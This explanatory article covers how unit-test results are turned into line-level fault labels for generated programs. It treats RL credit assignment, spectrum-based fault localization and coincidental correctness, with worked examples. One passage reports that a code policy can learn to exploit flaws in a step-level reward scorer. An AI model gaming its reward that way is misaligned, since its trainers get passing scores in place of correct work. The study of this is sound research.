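# Using unit tests to label which lines of a generated program are faulty

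## What a test result says about a program and leaves open about its lines

A unit test is an input to a program and a check on its output. Programmers write unit tests to catch their own mistakes, and developers of language models run them on generated code to measure how well a model programs and to train it. The result applies to the whole program. If a fifty-line program returns the wrong number, the test fails whether one line is wrong or forty. Researchers in software engineering, and more recently in machine learning, have tried to turn these results into line labels, which are marks or scores that rate a single line as right or faulty.

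### Tests, oracles and coverage

A function that recognises leap years is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It is the running example of *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of how language models help to judge program outputs. A year is a leap year if it divides by 4, except that years dividing by 100 do not count unless they also divide by 400. Here is an attempt in Python, where `%` gives the remainder of a division:

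```python
def is_leap_year(y):
    if y % 400 == 0:      # line 1
        return True       # line 2
    if y % 100 == 0:      # line 3
        return True       # line 4
    return y % 4 == 0     # line 5
```

Line 4 is wrong because it should return `False`. A unit test for this function consists of an input and an expected output, such as 2024 and `True`, and the function passes if it returns the expected output for that input. A test suite is the set of unit tests that someone uses to judge one program.

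The source of a test's expected output is called the oracle. It may be a person who knows the calendar, or a reference solution, which is a program the tester takes to be correct. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, point out that without an automatic oracle a human has to decide whether each output is right. Oracles can be wrong too. A tester who believes that 1900 was a leap year will write a test that the faulty function passes and a correct function fails. When a correct program fails at least one test, the result is called a false failure. Language models that write tests are also prone to giving wrong expected outputs, because they tend to copy what the code does. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which generating tests from faulty code cut the share of faults the tests detected from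 25% to about 14%.

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that at least one test executes. The input 2024 runs lines 1, 3 and 5 of the leap-year function, so a suite with that test alone covers 60% of the five lines. Adding the input 2000 also covers line 2 and brings coverage to 80%. The function passes both tests although line 4 is wrong. It is therefore a false pass, meaning a wrong program that passes every test in the suite. Line 4 runs only for years that divide by 100 but not by 400, such as 1900. Adding a test for 1900 brings coverage to 100%, and the function fails that test. However, the failing run executes lines 1, 3 and 4, and the test result doesn't show that line 4 is the faulty one.

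In this function, every input that reaches line 4 gets a wrong answer, so a suite with full coverage and correct expected outputs will fail. Other programs can pass such a suite despite a faulty line. Software engineers distinguish a fault (an incorrect step in the code) from an error (an incorrect state while the program runs) and a failure (an incorrect output). *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* (2016), a survey of methods for finding faults, treats these as three successive stages. A test fails only if the run executes the fault, the fault corrupts the state, and the corruption reaches the output. If the run executes the faulty line but the output is still correct, testers call this coincidental correctness.

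### Training a model on test results

In reinforcement learning from test results, the code-writing model being trained is called the policy. For each task, the policy generates one or more programs token by token, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. The training system then runs the tests and computes an outcome reward, which is a single reward for the finished program. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the most common form, which is 1 if the program passes all unit tests and 0 otherwise. A short teaching example in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the program and its tests to a temporary folder, runs them with a three-second limit, and returns 1 if the test run reports success and 0 otherwise. A program that does not parse, one that loops forever and one with a single misplaced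 minus sign all get 0.

The reward then has to change the policy's weights. The standard estimate of the direction in which to change them, the policy gradient, takes this form in Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*:

ĝ = average over all tokens t of [ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) · Âₜ ]

Here sₜ is the task description plus everything the policy has written so far, aₜ is the token it wrote next, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability it gave to that token. The symbol ∇ stands for the change in the weights that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. Âₜ is the advantage, which sets how much training raises the token's probability in that position, or lowers it if Âₜ is negative. Âₜ is the only term in the formula that depends on which parts of the program were judged good or bad.

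Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm from that 2017 paper, limits how far one update can move the policy. It multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and gives no credit for pushing this ratio beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it. PPO usually gets its advantages from a value model, a second network that estimates how much reward the policy will go on to earn from an unfinished program. Suppose the estimate is 0.6 before a certain line and 0.1 after it. In the simplest version, every token in that line gets an advantage of −0.5, while a line that doesn't change the estimate gets 0. PPO can therefore single out a line in principle, but the value model has to learn these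 estimates from the same whole-program rewards, and training it takes a lot of compute.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning, removes the value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the original experiments. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the answer gets that same number. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that dividing by the standard deviation distorts training, because it gives extra weight to questions that nearly all answers get right or nearly all get wrong. In a group of sixteen with one success, the standard deviation is 0.24, against 0.5 in a group with eight, so the division about doubles the relative weight of the group with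 one success. The paper also dropped a second division, by the length of the answer, which had made the penalty per token lighter for long wrong answers. The advantage is then just the reward minus the group's average. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (Dong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Xiaomi that starts from this simpler version, with groups of sixteen attempts and models of up to 1.02 trillion parameters. The method also ranks the attempts that pass by quality, but it still gives each attempt one number for all the tokens the model wrote.

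If a group of four programs receives rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25, so the passing program gets an advantage of 0.75 and each failing program gets −0.25. If one of the failing programs has twelve lines of ten tokens each and only one line is wrong, training penalizes all 120 tokens equally, even though 110 of them belong to correct lines.

The errors from giving every line its program's advantage partly cancel, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. If one of four programs passes and all four open with the same line, that line receives 0.75 once and −0.25 three times, for a total of 0. A good line that the passing program shares with only one failing program receives a total of 0.5. Good lines that occur only in failing programs are wrongly penalized, and this error evens out only over many samples. If all four programs fail, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns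 nothing from the task.

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of an output deserve the reward or penalty given to the whole. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on the problem, Zhang (2026) judges the uniform advantage crude but workable for short outputs, and less informative as outputs get longer. In one setup Zhang cites, a model repairing software took about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. A single wrong command at turn 3 would then lead to the same penalty for dozens of correct actions after it.

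One remedy is a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of an output. For code, Dai and colleagues treat each line as a step. These scores must still be converted into advantages, and the conversion can spread one line's score to other lines. In the version that *DeepSeekMath* describes, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later ones, so a low score on line 7 of the twelve-line program lowers the advantages of lines 1 to 7 and does not affect lines 8 to 12.

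Researchers disagree about whether finer credit is worth the trouble. In a comparison on two mathematics benchmarks with a small model, *DeepSeekMath* got better results from step scores than from outcome rewards. The same company's later reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, used outcome rewards alone, probably because a policy can learn to exploit the flaws of a step scorer, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Kumar, Kumar and Gupta (2026), in *Execution-Grounded Credit Assignment for GRPO in Code Generation*, argue that credit assignment becomes the main bottleneck once a model's programs run without crashing but fail on some small point of logic. R1 shows that a model can learn without line labels, but how much faster it might learn with good ones is still unknown and depends on whether anyone can identify the faulty line.

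### Four meanings of "the faulty line"

Often nobody can, at least not without a further convention. This function should return the perimeter of a rectangle of width w and height h:

```python
def perimeter(w, h):
    s = w + h
    return s
```

The program returns 5 for a 2 by 3 rectangle, but the correct perimeter is 10. A programmer can fix it by changing the first line of the body to `s = 2 * (w + h)` or the second to `return 2 * s`. Either change is enough on its own, but making both gives 20, which is also wrong.

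*Program Repair by Stepwise Correctness Enhancement* (Diallo, Ghardallou and Mili, 2016) defines a fault as a part of a program that can be replaced so that the program is correct on more inputs, including all those on which it was correct before. Its example program should add up the array entries a[1] to a[N] but adds a[0] to a[N−1] instead. One can repair it by shifting the start and end of the loop, which takes two edits, or by replacing a[i] with a[i+1] inside the loop. By the definition the program contains two faults, but either repair alone makes it correct, and the other part is then no longer a fault.

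Real software behaves in much the same way. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) had language models repair bugs from two standard collections, SWE-bench Verified (Python) and Defects4J (Java), several times under different conditions. When the same model successfully repaired the same bug at least twice, the repairs changed different lines in 39.3% of the Python cases and 44.7% of the Java cases. A repair counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests, so a few may be wrong despite passing, but hardly enough to explain such large figures. In 20.0% of the Python bugs and 28.8% of the Java bugs, the official repair only adds lines, so it changes none of the lines in the faulty program.

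Researchers have settled on at least four meanings of a faulty line, and the perimeter function shows how they come apart.

1. The line that a repair changes. This is the usual yardstick for methods that search for bugs: *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization Families and Their Combinations* (2018) counts as faulty whatever the developer's repair modified or deleted. When the repair only inserts code, that study blames the line just after the insertion, while *An Empirical Study of Fault Localization in Python Programs* (2023) also includes the location just before it. For the perimeter function the label depends on which of the two repairs the developer happened to write.

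2. The line whose alteration makes tests fail. Here one starts from a correct program, changes a single line and runs the tests. The altered copy is a mutant, and the position of the change is known from the start. But delete the `2 *` from a correct program that doubles in its first line, or from one that doubles in its second, and the result is the same faulty function (give or take a pair of brackets), with the label on a different line.

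3. The first line after which no correct completion exists. The question concerns a prefix, the first lines of a program up to a given line. After `s = w + h` one can still write `return 2 * s`, so the first line is innocent and `return s` is at fault. This meaning is lenient towards early lines, since later code can overwrite almost any bad assignment. Nor can anyone try every completion. Dai and colleagues let the policy attempt a limited number and accept the prefix if one of them passes the tests, which makes the label depend partly on the policy's skill.

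4. The first line where execution departs from a reference run. Kumar and colleagues run the faulty program and a reference solution on the same failing input and look for the earliest point at which their states differ. If the reference doubles in its first line, s is 5 in one run and 10 in the other straight away, and the first line takes the blame. If the reference doubles on return, the runs agree until the last line.

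Only the third meaning gives a single answer for the perimeter function without information about the function's history or about another program. Each method that labels lines from test results either adopts one of the four meanings or uses a statistical substitute, such as a suspiciousness score. This score ranks a line by how strongly its execution is associated with failing tests, and it does not require a definition of a fault.

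## Ranking lines by which tests run them, and what added tests change

Spectrum-based fault localisation is the standard way to compute suspiciousness scores. It uses records of which lines each test executed (the spectrum) and which tests failed. If all the failing tests executed a line and few of the passing tests did, that line is the first to examine, although this pattern doesn't prove that it is faulty.

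The record of executed lines forms a coverage matrix, with a row for each test, a column for each line, and a 1 wherever the test ran the line. Together with the test results, it gives four counts for every line:

- ef, the number of failing tests that ran the line
- nf, the number of failing tests that did not run it
- ep, the number of passing tests that ran it
- np, the number of passing tests that did not run it

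A formula turns these counts into a score. *Spectrum-based Software Fault Localization* lists ten such formulas, of which Tarantula and Ochiai are among the most widely used. Jones and Harrold (2005), in *Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique*, define the Tarantula score as

Tarantula = (ef / F) / (ef / F + ep / P)

where F is the total number of failing tests (ef + nf) and P the total number of passing tests (ep + np). The formula compares the share of failing tests that ran the line with the share of passing tests that did. A line that every test runs scores 0.5, and a line that only failing tests run scores 1. Ochiai, which software engineers borrowed from molecular biology, is

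Ochiai = ef / √(F × (ef + ep))

This is the geometric mean of two proportions: the share of failing tests that ran the line, and the share of the line's runs that ended in failure. Passing tests that never run the line do not affect this score, but under Tarantula they increase P, which raises the line's score if both passing and failing tests have run it.

### The median function

The usual textbook example is a function that should return the middle one of three numbers. Jones and Harrold used it, and Abou Assi, Trad and colleagues (2018), in *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, repeat it with slightly different line numbers, which are the ones used here. Translated into Python, it reads:

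```python
def median(x, y, z):
    m = z              # line 1
    if y < z:          # line 2
        if x < y:      # line 3
            m = y      # line 4
        elif x < z:    # line 5
            m = y      # line 6
    else:              # line 7
        if x > y:      # line 8
            m = y      # line 9
        elif x > z:    # line 10
            m = x      # line 11
    return m           # line 12
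```

Line 6 is wrong because it should set `m` to `x`. Only one of the suite's six tests fails. For the input 2, 1, 3, the function returns 1 instead of 2. In the table, a dot means the test ran the line.

| Line | 2,1,3 | 3,3,5 | 5,3,4 | 1,2,3 | 5,5,5 | 3,2,1 | Tarantula | Ochiai | Tarantula without 3,3,5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | • | • | • | • | • | • | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
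| 2 | • | • | • | • | • | • | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
| 3 | • | • | • | • | | | 0.625 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 4 | | | | • | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | • | • | • | | | | 0.714 | 0.577 | 0.800 |
| 6 | • | • | | | | | 0.833 | 0.707 | 1.000 |
| 7 | | | | | • | • | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | | | | | • | • | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | | | | | | • | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | | | | | • | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | | | | | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | • | • | • | • | • | • | 0.500 | 0.408 | 0.500 |
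| Result | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | | | |

The one failing test ran line 6, and so did one of the five passing tests, so the line's Tarantula score is 1 / (1 + 1/5), or 0.833, the highest in the program. That passing test, 3, 3, 5, runs the faulty assignment, but x and y are equal, so copying the wrong one doesn't change the result. Without this test, no passing test runs line 6, and the line's score becomes 1 / (1 + 0), or 1.0.

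Line 6 ranks first with or without the test 3, 3, 5. A cruder early technique takes the lines that the failing test ran and removes any that a passing test also ran. This leaves only line 6 when 3, 3, 5 is excluded, but it leaves no lines when all six tests are used. Jones and Harrold report that most faulty lines are run by both passing and failing tests, so they prefer a score that allows for an occasional passing run.

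Removing the test 5, 3, 4 instead hurts the ranking more, because that test is the only one of the six that runs line 5 and skips line 6. Without it, the two lines tie at 0.8, so the ranking no longer separates them.

### Lines that no formula can separate

Lines run by exactly the same tests form an ambiguity group. Their columns in the coverage matrix are identical, so their four counts are too, and any formula based on those counts gives them the same score. The six tests divide the twelve lines of the median function into nine groups: lines 1, 2 and 12; lines 7 and 8; and seven lines on their own.

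Some groups of lines share a score no matter how many tests are added. In code without branches, any test that runs the first line also runs the last, unless the program crashes in between. The two-line perimeter function from the previous section has no branches, so a single test takes its line coverage from 0 to 100%, and a thousand more would still leave both lines with the same score. The program's branching therefore limits how finely spectrum-based labels can distinguish between lines.

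Other groups of lines stay tied only because nobody has written a test that would separate them. Perez, Abreu and van Deursen (2017), in *A Test-suite Diagnosability Metric for Spectrum-based Fault Localization Approaches*, describe a program that measures distance to the ground and subtracts two sensor readings in the wrong order. Its four tests achieve full branch coverage, meaning they take every branch at least once, and one of them fails. But only the failing test reaches the subtraction. Six of the 12 lines run in that test and no other, so they tie for first place in the ranking.

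Which test to add depends on which group matters. An and Yoo (2022), in *FDG*, illustrate this with a program of five elements, e1 to e5, of which e3 is faulty. An element can be a line or a larger unit such as a method. One test passes and two fail:

- Both failing tests run e3 and e4, and the passing test runs neither. Their Ochiai score is 1.00.
- One of the two failing tests runs e1 and e2, and the passing test runs neither. Their score is 0.71.
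- Only the passing test runs e5, which scores 0.

An and Yoo then consider four candidate tests. Two of them don't separate any pair, because they run both members of each pair or neither. A third runs only one of e1 and e2, which separates those two but not the pair at the top of the list. The fourth runs e3 without e4, and it fails. All three failing tests have now run e3, so the faulty element keeps its score of 1.00 and ranks first alone, while e4 drops to 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82.

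A test that runs every line cannot separate tied lines, though it may raise coverage by reaching lines that no earlier test reached. It adds a 1 to every column of the matrix, so equal columns stay equal. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Learning a Precise Measurement for Fault Diagnosis Capability of Test Cases*, show this with a simplified real bug from a Java mathematics library. The search starts with one failing test, which runs lines in six methods, and all six tie with an Ochiai score of 1.000. The first added test passes and also runs all of those lines, so every score falls to 0.707 and the six methods remain tied.

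### Scoring a suite by how well it separates lines

A test suite that isolates faults can have the same line coverage as one that only runs the faulty lines, so researchers have devised other measures, three of which need only the coverage matrix.

Test-for-Diagnosis (TfD) is the number of ambiguity groups. For the median suite it is 9, out of a possible 12.

EntBug looks at density, the share of ones in the matrix, and is highest when the density is one half:

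EntBug = 1 − |1 − 2 × density|

The argument for a density of one half comes from information theory. A test gives the most information when it is as likely to fail as to pass. If the fault is equally likely to be on any line, a test that runs half of the lines has an even chance of running the faulty one. The six median tests run 34 of the 72 possible test-line pairs, a density of 0.47, which gives an EntBug value of 0.94.

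A useless test suite can still have the ideal density. Perez and colleagues give the example of one test that runs two of four components, repeated four times, which has a density of exactly one half. They therefore multiply three terms and call the product DDU, for density, diversity and uniqueness. The density term is the one EntBug uses. Diversity is the probability that two tests drawn at random run different sets of lines, and uniqueness is the number of ambiguity groups divided by the number of lines. In the median suite, only one of the 15 pairs of tests runs the same lines (3, 3, 5 and 2, 1, 3), so diversity is 0.93. The density term is 0.94 and uniqueness is 9/12, so DDU is 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.75, or 0.66.

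Perez and colleagues tested whether DDU helps on Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs. For each bug, they used EvoSuite, a tool that generates Java tests by evolutionary search, to build one suite with high DDU and another with high branch coverage. They took the expected outputs from the correct version of each program, so there were no oracle errors to affect the results. The DDU suite ranked the fault higher for 77% of the 186 bugs that allowed a comparison. The median share of the code to inspect before reaching the fault was 10% with DDU and 31% with branch coverage, although the DDU suites covered fewer branches (75% against 85%). The DDU suites also contained more tests (a median of 374 against 291), which may account for part of their advantage.

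Those suites existed before anyone knew of a failure. When a test has already failed, a measure can also account for which code the failing test ran, and An and Yoo found that this matters more. For each of 351 faults from Defects4J, they started with a suite that had a single failing test, added ten of the developers' own tests chosen by one of the measures, and ranked the program's methods by the Ochiai score of their most suspicious line. Some of the measures they compared, including Prox and S3, also use test results. Prox picks the tests whose coverage is most like that of the failing tests. S3 picks tests that split ambiguity groups evenly, giving priority to groups that failing tests run.

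| How the ten tests were chosen | Faulty method ranked first | Faulty method in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| No tests added | 4 | 65 |
| EntBug | 12 | 101 |
| DDU | 17 | 127 |
| TfD | 39 | 149 |
| Prox | 50 | 195 |
| S3 | 70 | 180 |
| FDG | 68 | 222 |
| All tests (about 4,200) | 110 | 277 |

EntBug did badly because each developer-written test ran only a small part of these large libraries. Density stayed far below one half, so EntBug chose the tests with the most coverage in all ten rounds, and its results were identical to those of a rule that picks the largest tests. DDU scored below TfD even though one of its three terms, uniqueness, is the same idea as TfD. An and Yoo attribute this to the other two terms, which favour large tests and tests unlike the failing one.

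TfD also has a weakness, because it counts all groups alike. In the bug that Zhao and colleagues describe, ten tests chosen by TfD split up the lines of three correct methods. None of them ran any line of the faulty method or of two others, so those last three methods remained tied at 1.000.

FDG, short for fault diagnosability gain, is An and Yoo's own measure. It uses the current suspiciousness scores to decide which test to add next. One part, called Split, estimates how much ambiguity would remain after a test t:

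Split(t) = 1 − (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ p(g) × (|g| − 1)

Here n is the number of elements, the sum runs over the groups that would exist after adding t to the suite, |g| is the size of a group, and p(g) is the group's share of the total suspiciousness. In the five-element program, e3 and e4 hold 59% of the suspiciousness and e1 and e2 hold 41%. A test that splits neither pair scores 0.75, one that splits e1 from e2 scores 0.85, and one that splits e3 from e4 scores 0.90. The other part, Cover, adds up the suspiciousness scores of the elements that the test runs and divides by n. FDG is a weighted average of the two parts, with equal weights by default. It requires the new test's coverage but not its result, so it can be used to choose a test before anyone has worked out the correct output.

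Zhao and colleagues later replaced such hand-written formulas with a small neural network. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for how far each chosen test moved the fault up the ranking. With developer-written tests, the network ranked 28.2% more faults first than TfD did and roughly matched FDG. Its lead over TfD shrank to 3.0% with tests from EvoSuite.

### Adding generated tests with ten human judgements

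Developers who have just seen a failure rarely have thousands of relevant tests to choose from. An and Yoo therefore started their main experiment with only the known failing tests for 349 Defects4J faults, an average of 2.3 per fault. They then gave EvoSuite three or ten minutes per fault to generate more tests for the suspected classes. With ten minutes, it produced between 34 and 964 tests per fault, depending on the project.

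Test inputs are easier to generate than correct expected outputs. EvoSuite records whatever the program returns as the expected output, so a test generated from a faulty program may treat the fault as correct behaviour. In one Defects4J bug, a function that should return the larger of two numbers returned −1653 for the inputs 0 and −1653, and EvoSuite recorded −1653 as the expected output. A person has to check such a test and identify the output as wrong. In each round of the experiment, FDG chose one generated test, a simulated person judged its expected output, and the Ochiai scores were recomputed. An and Yoo simulated the judgement by running the test on the repaired program and counting it as a failing test if it did not pass there.

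After ten judgements, the faulty method ranked first for 58 faults, up from 5, and in the top ten for 147, up from 68. The paper's introduction gives the starting top-ten figure as 63, but its results section gives 68, which fits the 2.2-fold increase the paper reports. The procedure ranks methods, which can contain many lines, so these figures overstate how well it would find a faulty line.

The first judgements raised the top-ten count the most. With the ten-minute suites, it rose from 68 to 101 after one judgement, 123 after three, 135 after five and 148 after ten. The choice of formula mattered less than in the experiment with developer-written tests. With the same ten-minute suites, S3 reached 146 and Prox 138.

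Few of the generated tests exposed the fault. Even with ten minutes of generation, the average per bug ranged from 0.4 in one project to 2.5 in another. Most of the improvement came from passing tests, which lowered the scores of methods without the fault. This works as long as passing tests mostly run correct code, because a passing test that runs the faulty line lowers that line's score too.

An and Yoo also simulated human mistakes by reversing each judgement with a fixed probability. The results got gradually worse as the error rate rose, but up to a rate of 30%, the top-ten count still increased as more judgements came in, because later correct judgements made up for earlier wrong ones. They cite an earlier experiment in which qualified crowd workers judged such outputs with an accuracy above 69%, so an error rate of about 30% is what one might expect from such workers.

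Random errors are milder, though, than the faults that language models copy from the code into the tests they write. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* found that generated tests that enforce a fault were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as tests that reveal it. A test enforces a fault if it passes on the faulty code and fails once the code is repaired. In one case, the injected fault inverted a check for a missing component, and the generated test required the error message that the inverted check produces.

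The median function shows how one such test can change a score. Suppose someone adds the input 4, 2, 6, for which the faulty function returns 2 although the correct answer is 4. If the test's expected output is 4, the test fails. Two failing tests and one passing test have then run line 6, so its Ochiai score rises from 0.707 to 0.816. If the tester instead copies the expected output from the program, the same input runs the same lines, but the test passes and the score falls from 0.707 to 0.577.

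Adding tests may also not help if they are too similar. Delta debugging shrinks a failing input by repeatedly removing parts and checking whether what remains still fails, and each input it tries can serve as another test. *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) used these tests to rank statements. With every ranking formula, the median fault was about halfway down the list or lower, so the scores were of little use as line labels. The same tests gave better results when used to rank conditions in the program, such as whether a comparison was true.

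### Statistical ranking on 310 Python bugs

The better results for conditions suggest that line coverage may record too little. In the median function, all tests that reach line 6 cover the same lines, but the failing one reaches it with x greater than y. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, examined whether details like this improve the ranking of lines in real software. They used all 310 reproducible bugs in Tests4Py, a collection of Python faults from 20 projects, and set the method and success criteria before computing any results.

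In their baseline, the median bug came with 20 tests, one of which failed, and the tests ran 1,182 lines. The plain Tarantula formula put a line that the developers' repair changed in first place for 16.7% of the bugs, and plain Ochiai did so for 16.0%. Each formula put a repaired line in the top ten for just over half of the bugs. These figures probably understate the methods' accuracy a little, since a different repair might have changed the line that ranked first, but they are still low for anyone who wants to mark only one line as faulty. Code written for training tasks is usually much shorter than 1,182 lines, which makes it easier to rank the right line first by chance, but it also tends to have fewer branches for the tests to separate.

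For each test run, Smytzek and Zeller recorded seventeen kinds of execution features. These included the values of variables, the outcomes of conditions, and which assignment had supplied the value that a later line used. For every bug, they trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to tell failing runs from passing ones. The method gave extra weight to the lines where the features the forest relied on most occurred, and blended these weights into the scores of five formulas.

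On the median function, which is one of the 310 bugs, this worked well. Line coverage alone gives the faulty line a score of 0.833 and its nearest rival 0.714, and with the feature weights these became 1.000 and 0.621. Over the whole collection it made almost no difference:

| Method (averages over five formulas) | Repaired line ranked first | Repaired line in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas alone | 15.3% | 47.3% |
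| With learned feature weights | 16.1% | 49.7% |
| With random feature weights | 17.3% | 49.8% |
| With the best possible weights | 49.4% | 77.9% |
| Ranker trained on other projects | 29.0% | 67.9% |

Random weights did at least as well as learned ones, so the learned weights provided no useful information about where the fault was. This was because there were too few failing tests. In 72% of the bugs there was just one, and a median of 62,425 features were available to explain it. With a single failing run, many features differ between it and all the passing runs, and training gives no basis for choosing among them. Even for bugs with at least three failing and three passing runs, retraining the forest with a different random seed changed nearly all of its twenty most important features. A feature can also separate the runs perfectly and still be far from the fault, at the point where the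 damage becomes visible.

For the row with the best possible weights, Smytzek and Zeller gave the repaired lines the largest weight the method allows. Even then, a repaired line ranked first for only half of the bugs. This is partly because the method multiplies each weight by the line's original score, and 20.8% of the repaired lines had an original score of zero, typically because no failing test had run them. For three bugs, no test ran any line that the repair changed.

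After seeing these results, Smytzek and Zeller trained a single model to recognise repaired lines from the formulas' scores, the execution features and the order of events in each run. It ranked the lines of each project after training only on the bugs of the other 19. This nearly doubled the share of bugs with a repaired line in first place, to 29.0%. The average position of the repaired lines improved from 24% of the way down the list to 8%. Most of the gain came from the features and the order of events, since the same model trained only on the formulas' scores put a repaired line first for 17.6% of bugs. Training on other bugs thus provided some of the information that a single failing test could not.

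## Tests that run a faulty line and still pass

Suspiciousness formulas lower a line's score each time a passing test runs it. This is sound only if running a faulty line usually makes a test fail, but tests often run faulty lines and still pass.

A test fails only if the run reaches the faulty line, the line puts the program into a wrong state (infection), and the wrong state reaches the output (propagation). Line coverage records only whether a run reached the line. Abou Assi and colleagues mention a newer version of this model that also requires the test to check the part of the output that is wrong. A test that checks only the length of a sorted list will pass even if the order is wrong.

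This function, simplified from an example in Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, can meet or miss each of the last two conditions of the basic model:

```python
def f(x):
    x = 3 * x     # line 1, should be x = 2 + x
    x = x % 4     # line 2
    return x      # line 3
```

| Input | x after line 1 (faulty, correct) | Output (faulty, correct) | Result |
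|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12, 6 | 0, 2 | fails |
| 5 | 15, 7 | 3, 3 | passes despite a wrong state |
| 1 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | passes, and the state was never wrong |

The input 1 is a case of weak coincidental correctness, because the test runs the faulty line but the state stays correct. The median function's passing test 3, 3, 5 was another. The input 5 is a case of strong coincidental correctness, because the state becomes wrong but the output is still correct. Many researchers use "coincidental correctness" only for the strong form, so percentages from different studies are often not comparable.

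The faulty and correct values after line 1 differ by 2(x − 1), which is a multiple of 4 when x is odd, so the function passes on every odd number and fails on every even one. A tester who tried only odd numbers would get 100% line coverage and a false pass, however many tests they ran.

### How a program loses a wrong value

Line 2 hides the wrong value because it maps many inputs to the same output. Voas and Miller proposed measuring this with the domain-to-range ratio, which is the number of possible inputs to a piece of code divided by the number of possible outputs. The higher the ratio, the more information the code discards. Abou Assi and colleagues illustrate it with a variable x that can take the values 1 to 5, where 4 is the wrong value. These three statements have the same ratios as their examples:

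| Statement | Results for x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Ratio | When a wrong 4 goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `y = x + 1` | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 5/5 = 1 | never |
| `y = x % 3` | 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 | 5/3 = 1.67 | if x should have been 1 |
| `y = x >= 3` | no, no, yes, yes, yes | 5/2 = 2.5 | if x should have been 3 or 5 |

The ratio doesn't reflect how evenly the inputs are spread over the outputs. Both `x >= 3` and `x == 5` have a ratio of 2.5, but `x == 5` hides a wrong 4 in three cases (when x should have been 1, 2 or 3), while `x >= 3` hides it in two. Clark and Hierons later proposed squeeziness, the entropy of the inputs minus the entropy of the outputs. If all five values are equally likely, `x >= 3` loses 1.35 bits and `x == 5` loses 1.60. In their experiments, squeeziness predicted hidden faults better than the ratio did.

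A program can also compute a wrong value and never use it. If a function computes a maximum incorrectly but returns it only when the caller asks for the maximum, every other call gives the right answer.

### How often it happens

Abou Assi and colleagues counted both forms in Defects4J, using 395 real faults from six Java libraries and the developers' own tests. For each fault, they inserted two checkers into the faulty program by hand, one to detect when a run reached the fault and the other to detect when the state just after it was wrong. In the simplest cases the second checker was a single comparison, but some needed a copy of the repaired code to compute the right value. Students wrote the checkers, and two of the paper's authors verified each one.

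Across all the faults, 930 tests failed, 35,466 passed despite a wrong state (strong cases), and 56,274 ran the fault without a wrong state (weak cases). That is 38.1 strong and 60.5 weak cases for each failing test. With so many passing runs, a faulty line that every failing test executes has an Ochiai score of only about 0.10, so a correct line that fewer passing tests run can easily score higher.

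Most of these tests come from one library, the Closure compiler. Without it, the figures drop to 7.2 strong and 8.3 weak cases per failing test. A Closure test runs 734 methods on average, and a Lang test runs 9. Across the six libraries, coincidental correctness tended to be more common where tests ran more methods, though the trend was not very strong. After the program's state had become wrong, passing runs tended to continue for longer than failing ones and to execute more conditions and remainder operations.

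These figures probably overstate the problem for newly written code. Defects4J contains faults that developers found and repaired in released projects, so most of them had already got past the tests that existed at the time. A newly generated program has not yet been tested, so its faults may be easier to expose.

An earlier study by members of the same group used 148 versions of ten small Java programs with artificial faults. Of all the tests in that study, 15.7% were strong cases and 56.4% were weak. The share of strong cases varied widely between faults, from none in 41 of the versions to 99.3% in one. In Defects4J, only 2.3% of tests were strong cases and 3.6% were weak, mainly because most tests of a large library run no code near the fault. Among the Defects4J tests that entered the faulty method, 30% were strong cases and 47% were weak. Programs written for training tasks are usually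 short, so most of their tests will run most of their lines, as in the earlier study.

Jahangirova and colleagues got a very different result for the strong form on almost the same set of Defects4J faults. They discarded the developers' tests and extended the test generator EvoSuite to run each fault up to 1,000 times. They then compared the values of variables in the faulty and repaired methods at matching points outside loops. In 53.8% of 258,372 runs, the fault had an effect visible outside the method. They found no wrong state in any of the other runs, so these were all weak cases rather than strong ones.

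This is partly because many faults give a wrong value no chance to disappear. In 35% of the methods, the repair changed a return statement or added a branch that returns or raises an error. The two studies also measured different things. Jahangirova and colleagues compared everything visible outside the method, while Abou Assi and colleagues counted a test as passing if the developers' assertions passed, even if those assertions checked only part of the result.

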